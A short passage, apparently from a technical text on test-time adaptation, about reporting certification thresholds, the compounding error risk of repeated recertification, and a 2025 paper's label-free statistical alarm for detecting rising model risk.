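Evaluators also need to state when they set the threshold and whether they changed it later. For the fairest comparison, they can run the unadapted source model on the same stream under the same threshold rule, which shows whether adaptation or recertification caused a change. Recertifying repeatedly requires more labels and also raises the chance that at least one certificate is wrong. If each of four independent certificates has a 10% chance of being wrong, that chance is 34%.

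An operator without labels can measure coverage in use but not silent failures. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) presents an alarm for this situation that uses a statistical test to detect rising risk while a model keeps adapting. It detects the rise not much later than a version that uses labels, but the delay may still be too long where late detection is harmful. The alarm also depends on an assumption about how well a substitute measure tracks the true errors, which can only be checked on a labelled stream.
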